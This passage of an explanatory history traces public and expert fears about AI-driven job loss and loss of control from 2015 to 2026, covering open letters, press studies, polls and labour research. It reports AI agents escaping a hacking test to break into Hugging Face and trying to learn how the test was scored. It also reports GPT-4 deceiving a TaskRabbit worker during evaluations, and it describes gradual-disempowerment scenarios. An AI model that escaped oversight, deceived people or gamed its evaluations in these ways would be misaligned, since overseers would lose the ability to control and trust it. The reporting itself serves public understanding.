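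The letter is short and mild. It praises AI's potential benefits, calls for research on avoiding its pitfalls and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction. An attached research agenda gives the details and covers both of the old fears. Its economics section covers which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how this will affect wages, and which policies might help the people who lose out. Its control section is about whether people who have built a system wrongly will still be able to fix it, and draws on the argument Steve Omohundro had made with his chess robot.

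Signing the letter required little commitment. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still agree that AI should do what people want, and LeCun remained a prominent sceptic about extinction. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what AI experts expected to happen, but better evidence that work on control had become respectable, which it had not been when Omohundro's audiences shouted at him. Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

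### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, so he saw no useful way to begin. He thought the effect of machines on jobs was more urgent and that talk of killer robots distracted people from it.

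Ng's comparison implies that the problem is far away and that people will be able to deal with it when it comes. Overpopulation suits the second claim because a colony fills up slowly and its inhabitants can see it happening. Bostrom's treacherous turn would give no such warning, so waiting for the problem to appear would be the wrong policy. Stuart Russell answered Ng by comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In his version, the problem arises on the first day, so the travellers have to solve it before they leave.

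Russell's comparison is fairer to what companies were doing, since several, including DeepMind, openly aimed to build general intelligence. But it does not resolve Ng's practical objection that researchers in 2015 had no such system to experiment on, and that work on an imaginary one might prove useless. When to start depends on both how distant the danger is and how long a solution would take, and neither man could know either. Job loss, which worried Ng more, was also largely a forecast, as American unemployment was then about 5.5 per cent and falling.

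Researchers on both sides disliked the way newspapers illustrated the debate. Articles about Hawking or the open letter often appeared beside a picture of the red-eyed metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. Sceptics such as Ng thought these pictures frightened people about software that could barely label photographs, and some feared a public backlash or a collapse in funding once the excitement passed. Tegmark, who took the danger seriously, thought the pictures misrepresented it. He wrote on his institute's website that such articles summed up the scenario AI researchers did not worry about. The pictures suggested that the danger was a conscious or evil robot with a body and a gun. Tegmark was worried about a very capable system with the wrong goal, which might need only an internet connection to do harm.

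### Measuring the fears

Horvitz also helped measure how far press coverage had changed. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic and ticked the hopes and concerns it mentioned.

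The share of articles that discussed AI fell to its lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But both fears grew at the same time in the newspaper's coverage of AI. Loss of control came up more than three times as often in recent years as in the 1980s. Concern about AI's effect on work also rose sharply, while hopeful remarks about work became rarer.

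The figures for loss of control are less reliable than the trend suggests. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, so a few articles could change a year's result. A paragraph counted as a mention if just one worker marked it, and when Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not belong. Their definition of loss of control also included fiction, giving Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. Using a program trained on the newspaper paragraphs, they found the same rise in posts on the website Reddit from 2010 to 2015. This makes it less likely that the rise came only from one newspaper's editing, though Reddit's users were not typical of the public.

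Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge and Kate Coughlan of the BBC surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). About a quarter of those asked to explain AI in their own words described it as robots. Respondents were then given eight common stories about the future, four hopes and four fears, and asked how excited or concerned each made them feel. One pair contrasted a life of ease, in which machines do the work, with a future in which people become obsolete, and another contrasted human dominance through AI with an uprising of the machines.

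Only two of the eight stories, one about easier lives and one about longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. The researchers had classed AI that gave people power over others as a hope, but it worried more people than it excited. These results look much gloomier than the New York Times coverage, but the two studies measured different things. The newspaper published plenty of articles about search engines and medical diagnosis, while the survey asked people to react to extreme futures, several of them familiar from films. The survey is better evidence that the stories disturbed people than of what people expected to happen.

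Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked more about expectations in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. More people supported developing AI than opposed it, by 41 per cent to 22, but 82 per cent thought that robots and AI needed careful management. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that by 2028 machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Most AI researchers at the time expected this to take much longer.

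When asked what these machines would do to humanity, 26 per cent of Americans expected a good result and 34 per cent a bad one, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That option also covered lesser disasters, so the share who expected humanity to die out may have been smaller. Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate the importance of thirteen problems that governments and companies might have to manage, including technological unemployment and machines whose values differ from people's. Respondents rated surveillance, data privacy, cyber attacks and fake content online as the most important.

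## Letters, governments and the dispute over distraction, 2022–2024

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The program answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, and analysts estimated that it had a hundred million users two months later. Most people had encountered fears about machines only in films and newspapers, but now a copywriter could give the program a day's assignment and have it done in seconds.

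The fear of job loss spread to people who had thought themselves safe. Frey and Osborne had put writers and application developers at low risk in 2013, but ChatGPT could already do some of the work of both. In March 2023 *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. A task counted if the software could halve the time it took without making the result worse, so these figures, like Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, did not show how many people would lose their jobs.

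Researchers who worried about loss of control now had systems they could test. Andrew Ng had objected in 2015 that he saw no useful way to begin, but before OpenAI released the GPT-4 model in March 2023, outside testers checked whether it could deceive people and evade control. Prompted by the testers, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight and tricked a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. This was a small example of deception serving a harmless-sounding goal, as Omohundro had predicted, but the testers had set the task and helped with it. GPT-4 failed when they tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own.

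### Two fears in one paragraph

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from late March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This went much further than the institute's mild letter from Puerto Rico eight years before. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at first, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Some early names were false because the letter leaked on social media and pranksters added people who had not signed.

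In one paragraph of its letter, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk "loss of control of our civilization".

Unlike *R.U.R.*, the paragraph does not explain how one of these dangers leads to another. The institute presented whether to accept job loss and whether to risk losing control as separate decisions that people should not leave to "unelected tech leaders". Samuel Butler had thought control might pass to machines without anyone deciding that it should.

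The institute also proposed different remedies for the two fears. To prevent loss of control, it wanted laboratories to use the pause to write safety rules, and outside experts to check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". For job loss, it asked only for well-funded institutions to help society cope with economic disruption. The pause would have protected few jobs, since GPT-4 would have stayed on sale while businesses worked out how to use it.

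Experts on both fears signed the letter. They included Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who had all written or spoken about losing control of machines, and Michael Osborne, who helped produce the 47 per cent estimate. Andrew Yang, who had run for president promising a basic income because of automation, also signed. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and a few others. Most signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign, so Osborne's signature is weak evidence that he shared every worry in it.

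No leading laboratory paused. The institute believed the companies wanted to but felt pressure from competitors, as Vinge had predicted in 1993. It had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one, but no government did. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had incorporated a new AI company that same month.

### Hinton and the sentence about extinction

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks had helped make ChatGPT possible, had left Google. He had not signed the pause letter. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Millennial Source, *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?*, 2023).

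The newspaper implied that Hinton had left to criticise Google, and Swoboda and colleagues say much the same. Hinton denied it the same day. In a message reproduced in PhoneArena's *Creator of the tech behind ChatGPT leaves Google with a warning*, he wrote that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He was therefore offering a revised forecast, with reasons other researchers could examine, rather than evidence of misconduct.

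The largest language models had about a trillion connections, compared with roughly a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet they stored far more facts than any one person knows. Hinton concluded that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. Copies of a model could also share whatever each had learned. Comparing facts per connection overstates the model's advantage, because a model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and learns much less from each page. Sharing is a stronger reason for concern, since no person can pass on years of training to thousands of others in an afternoon.

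Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that when Hinton was asked that March whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". He also worried about jobs and fake pictures. He partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself that somebody else would have done it. In 1949, Norbert Wiener had also believed that others would develop automatic factories if he didn't, but he refused to work on them.

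On 30 May Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American charity. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. Meta's leaders had not signed.

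The three company heads had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work. The May statement did not commit them to anything or mention jobs. Its publishers pointed to a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but respondents could have been thinking of unemployment or fake news.

*Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) raised the suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world must be impressive. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A company's motive for issuing a warning also doesn't settle whether the warning is true, and the suspicion does little to explain the warnings from Hinton, who had just left the industry, or Bengio, who worked at a university.

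### The writers' strike

On 2 May, the day after the news about Hinton, some 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike. They were striking mainly over low pay from streaming services and the small number of writers on each programme. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios at first offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology.

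The writers feared that studios would use ChatGPT to cut their fees. A studio pays more for an original script than for a rewrite of somebody else's. If ChatGPT produced a poor first draft, the studio might hire a writer to fix it, call the job a rewrite and pay less for nearly the same work. The Nottingham knitters had faced a similar threat from wide frames.

The writers' strike lasted 148 days. Under the new contract, studios could not treat AI output as a writer's script or as source material, which protected writers' fees and credits. Studios could not force writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI systems on old scripts.

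The screenwriters were unusual in bargaining over chatbots when few if any of them had yet lost work to one. They could do so because they belonged to one strong union and the studios still needed them, advantages that freelance copywriters lacked. The contract could not stop a studio from ordering fewer programmes, or a company outside the agreement from making them with AI.

### A film at Camp David and a summit at Bletchley

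On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with both fears. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of safety tests. No model was then known to have used that many. The dangers it covered included a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order also told the Department of Labor to study how the government could help workers displaced by AI. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked it in January 2025.

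The Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, where Reagan had seen *WarGames* forty years earlier. The villain in *Dead Reckoning* is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, a White House aide who watched the film with Biden, said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

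Reed did not claim that the film had prompted the order, and the dates make that unlikely. The White House had published principles for AI in October 2022. On 4 May 2023 it summoned the heads of leading AI companies, and Biden dropped in on the meeting. Nine days after the film opened in July, the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven companies and said it was already preparing an executive order.

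The same report described Biden's alarm at fake images of himself and at software that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. Both were real and gave him reasons to act, whatever he thought of the Entity. The film may have made him more impatient, but nobody has traced a provision of the order to it, and Reed was promoting the order when he told the story. Reagan's question about *WarGames* is better evidence of a film's influence.

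Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named loss of control as one concern, along with bias and privacy. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. At an event in London that week, Musk told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that a point would come when nobody needed a job.

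More than a hundred organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity because it concentrated on remote dangers and left out the workers AI was already affecting. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in a speech in London, asking whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. This was effective rhetoric, but it changed the meaning of "existential" from a threat to humanity to a disaster for one person.

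### The distraction objection

Harris and the campaigners were drawing on the distraction objection, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Ng had made the same claim in 2015. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published before ChatGPT's release, records the same worry about talk of superintelligence.

The best-known version of the distraction argument came three days after the pause letter, from four people whose work the letter cited, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", argued that language models string words together without understanding them. Gebru complained, in remarks quoted by ForkLog, that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". She thought one of the biggest harms of these models came from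 claiming that they had "human-competitive intelligence".

DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by Gebru, published the four women's statement. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They listed harms already happening, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as a mind shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the product.

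Their statement focuses on workers but not on mass unemployment. They wrote about people traumatised by filtering violent or abusive output, gig workers struggling to pay bills, and artists whose work companies had taken for profit. They were unfair to claim that the pause letter addressed none of the current harms, since it raised concerns about propaganda and called for companies to be liable for damage. They had a stronger case about emphasis, because the institute's proposed pause applied to training future systems.

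In June the journal Nature took up the objection in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand". In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had replied to Hinton by warning of "sci-fi" dressed up as science. They were making a separate objection, that the fear is false because it came from fiction.

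Price answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He uses commercial flying as a standard, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. If AI had a one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would still be 800 deaths, and many experts thought the chance was far higher. Price was not a neutral judge, since he had signed the pause letter and co-founded a centre on existential risk, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

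Price's principle shows that somebody should study extinction, but not how much money or time they should have, or whether the study of biased software will suffer as a result. A person could accept all of his argument and still think extinction received too large a share of attention in 2023.

### Testing the objection

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such warnings affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

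Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

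The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction objection is right, the headlines should also have made people less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how ratings of that concern changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
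|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a change, and researchers usually require one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward to account for the number of hypotheses they tested. Six of the seven ratings rose, but only one rise was clearly larger than chance would explain. The best evidence for distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just missed the threshold. That fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, in which people rated every statement instead of one picked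 at random.

Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that warnings of extinction do not greatly distract readers, though the "do not distract" in their title is a little too strong. People in all the groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among the harms that worried them most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. If so, the warnings are unlikely to have displaced many other concerns.

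But people can rate two dangers highly on a questionnaire without having to choose between them. A legislator who spends a week on a bill about superintelligence cannot spend the same week on one about hiring software, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. The experiments also compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so they did not test whether articles about extinction take newspaper space from articles about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

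Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction objection, as it applies to institutions, into steps. Its proponents claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns companies and politicians towards future dangers. They infer from this that present harms get less attention. Risto Uuk, a co-author, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter.

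Funding for generative AI, which produces text and pictures, did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth better than warnings of extinction do. They also note that technology executives were powerful long before 2023. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills against faked images and vetoed one about catastrophic harm from the largest models.

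These examples show that politicians kept addressing present harms, but not how much more they might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Finding that out would require comparing similar governments that heard different warnings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, an engineer worried about bias might spend a month cleaning a model's training data, while one worried about superintelligence might consider that month wasted.

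Whether concern about extinction is a distraction also depends on how likely extinction is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and much less about values. When the researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs about extinction but only 37 per cent of those about jobs. As in Ricardo's day, an optimist about jobs may be talking about total employment and a pessimist about the people displaced, so both could be right.

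## Evidence for both fears, and what the public believes, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He thought American unemployment, then a little over 4 per cent, might rise to between 10 and 20 per cent. Even 10 per cent would have exceeded the average for 1983, when Wassily Leontief was comparing workers with farm horses.

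Beginners were plausibly at risk because they often do the parts of professional work that language models had learned to do, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and fixing simple code. An employer can replace them by hiring fewer people the following year, without dismissing anybody. Layoff figures would not include this, so economists looked at payrolls.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

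The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the economists found employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

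The 19 per cent gap measures these workers' employment relative to their peers', not the share who lost their jobs. If their peers' employment had grown by 10 per cent, theirs would have shrunk by about 11 per cent. Some of that decline would come from people who were never hired into these jobs and took other work instead.

Employers had reasons other than AI to hire fewer beginners. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists partly accounted for these factors by comparing workers within the same firm, since a company short of money would probably cut back on beginners in most jobs, including those that AI cannot do.

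Remote work is harder to rule out. People do most of the exposed jobs at a screen, and many of those jobs became remote in 2020. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, and that junior engineers benefited most. If remote teams train beginners badly, firms have a reason to prefer experienced workers, with or without AI. Unemployment among recent graduates was also above the national rate before ChatGPT existed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

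In 2025 the Stanford economists found that beginners started losing ground after late 2022, including in occupations that are hard to do remotely. If remote work were the whole explanation, this should have started in 2020 or 2021, and only in jobs that people can do from home. AI is therefore a likely cause of at least part of it. But people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so the finding does not show the mass unemployment that Amodei predicted within five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

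Other technology leaders played the danger down, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI made light of a coming "jobs apocalypse", though he admitted that his company had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI systems run on, thought chief executives were using AI as an easy excuse for layoffs. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted a shortage of workers. Huang's point is a good reason to trust payroll records over company announcements. Bezos made much the same promise as the Earl of Lauderdale did in 1812, and neither man named the new jobs.

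### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the agents escaped the test and carried out the attack without either company knowing at first.

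Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and reported on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

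OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, but nobody had told them to attack a real company or to organise themselves. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Knowing how scoring works would help an agent do well on almost any test, so this looks like the kind of instrumental goal that Steve Omohundro had predicted. Unlike the chess programs that Omohundro's critics had in mind, these agents could act in the real world, and several hundred of them chose to break the law.

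Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that stopping a machine requires information as well as a way to turn it off. OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents. It could contain them once it knew what they were doing, but it found out a week after the attack had ended.

To cause human extinction, agents would have to pursue a goal that conflicted with human survival, permanently prevent people from correcting them, and gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone or let everyone die. Finding out how a test is scored involves none of these. The break-in does weaken the common reassurance that an AI company would notice at once if its systems misbehaved, and it makes unauthorised action by machines harder to dismiss as science fiction. Estimates of the chance of extinction still depend on arguments about what more capable agents would do.

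### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI systems across the industry, the process I. J. Good had described in 1965. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies then coordinate on how fast to advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

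Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Such evaluators might have helped OpenAI discover its agents sooner, but they do not slow anyone down. The other two steps would slow companies down, but they depend on companies and countries trusting one another to hold back. The 2023 pause letter had failed because that trust was missing. This time the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported a slower pace, though they still had no agreement to slow down.

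Some Anthropic staff were more alarmed. The Straits Times reported that one researcher had resigned publicly earlier in September over the danger of extinction, and that another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that President Donald Trump called the talk of AI getting out of control a sick conspiracy and argued that slowing down would help China. The argument about China is a strong objection to slowing down alone. If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones might take the lead, and the United States would have given up military and economic advantages for little extra safety. However, winning the race would do little for a country that lost control of its own AI. The objection is also weaker against an agreement that includes China, which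 is what Amodei wanted, though somebody would have to check that both countries were keeping it.

### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no machine breaks a rule. Outside evaluators might catch agents that break out of a test, but they would do much less about this danger.

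They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, any company or government that kept relying on people would fall behind those that did not. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it. After enough replacements, a government could ignore a general strike, because everything would keep running without the workers.

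People usually rely on one kind of influence to protect another. Workers who cannot win a pay rise may vote for a party that will tax their employer, and citizens with a bad government may strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these kinds of influence together. Companies that need few people would still pay for lobbying, AI systems would write much of what people read and watch, and officials would depend on AI to draft and enforce rules. The loss of influence could become irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. As in *R.U.R.*, job loss leads to loss of control, but in this scenario that can happen without anyone arming the machines.

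Oil-rich countries offer some support for this. Their governments can live on oil revenue and need less from taxpayers, and political scientists have found that oil wealth tends to help authoritarian rulers stay in power. Norway, however, grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Pensioners are another difficult case for the argument, since politicians court them even though they do no paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the state still needs those workers. No country has yet governed a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

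Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to gain political power, but leave out the feedback that might slow the process, such as strikes, protests, laws and boycotts. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks that expecting a change can bring on a crisis before the change arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

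Many historical examples support Jedlička's objection, including the frame-breakers of 1811 and the Hollywood writers of 2023, but the outcomes of those two disputes also show its limit. The studios still needed the writers, who won terms on AI, while the mill owners could replace the Yorkshire croppers, who lost. If resistance works mainly while employers and governments depend on people, it has to come early. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably agree, since they propose ways to measure and protect human influence. Jedlička is right that the decline they describe is not inevitable, but he has not shown that people would resist in time.

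### What pollsters asked in 2026

Whether people resist will depend partly on what they expect, and in 2026 pollsters asked Americans about both fears many times. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have figures on jobs. Three polls cover control and extinction: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for which YouGov did the interviews; and Public First's poll for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the table, quotation marks enclose words from the pollsters' questions, and the rest is paraphrase.

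| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Will AI bring a decrease or "an increase in the number of job opportunities for people"? | 70% decrease, 7% increase |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Over the next 20 years, "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to…" | 71% fewer jobs, 5% more jobs |
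| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
| The Express Tribune, for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, with YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
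| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | Which is more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% agents |

Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs. In 2024, Pew found that 64 per cent expected fewer jobs, and by 2026 the share was 71 per cent. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in the eleven months to March 2026. Generation Z, roughly the people whose payroll records the Stanford economists studied, was the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

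General concern about AI, by contrast, rose early and then levelled off. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited went from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent the following summer, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The summer of 2026 seems to have changed little. In March, before the Hugging Face break-in, 55 per cent of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did.

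### How the wording changes the ranking

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and took Quinnipiac's result to mean that 73 per cent of Americans believe AI might threaten human survival. This slightly overstates the result, because the question contains both "could" and "potentially", and people can be somewhat concerned about an event they think very unlikely, such as a fire at home.

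Pollsters who ask about likelihood get lower numbers. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37 per cent called it significant or almost certain. The Argument, an American magazine, commissioned a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, and 27 per cent agreed that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI therefore ranges from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the question.

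Conditions in a question also affect how people answer. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by Bryson Gillette. About half thought that significant harm to humanity was very likely "without proper safeguards". A person who expects governments to impose safeguards could agree and still expect no harm.

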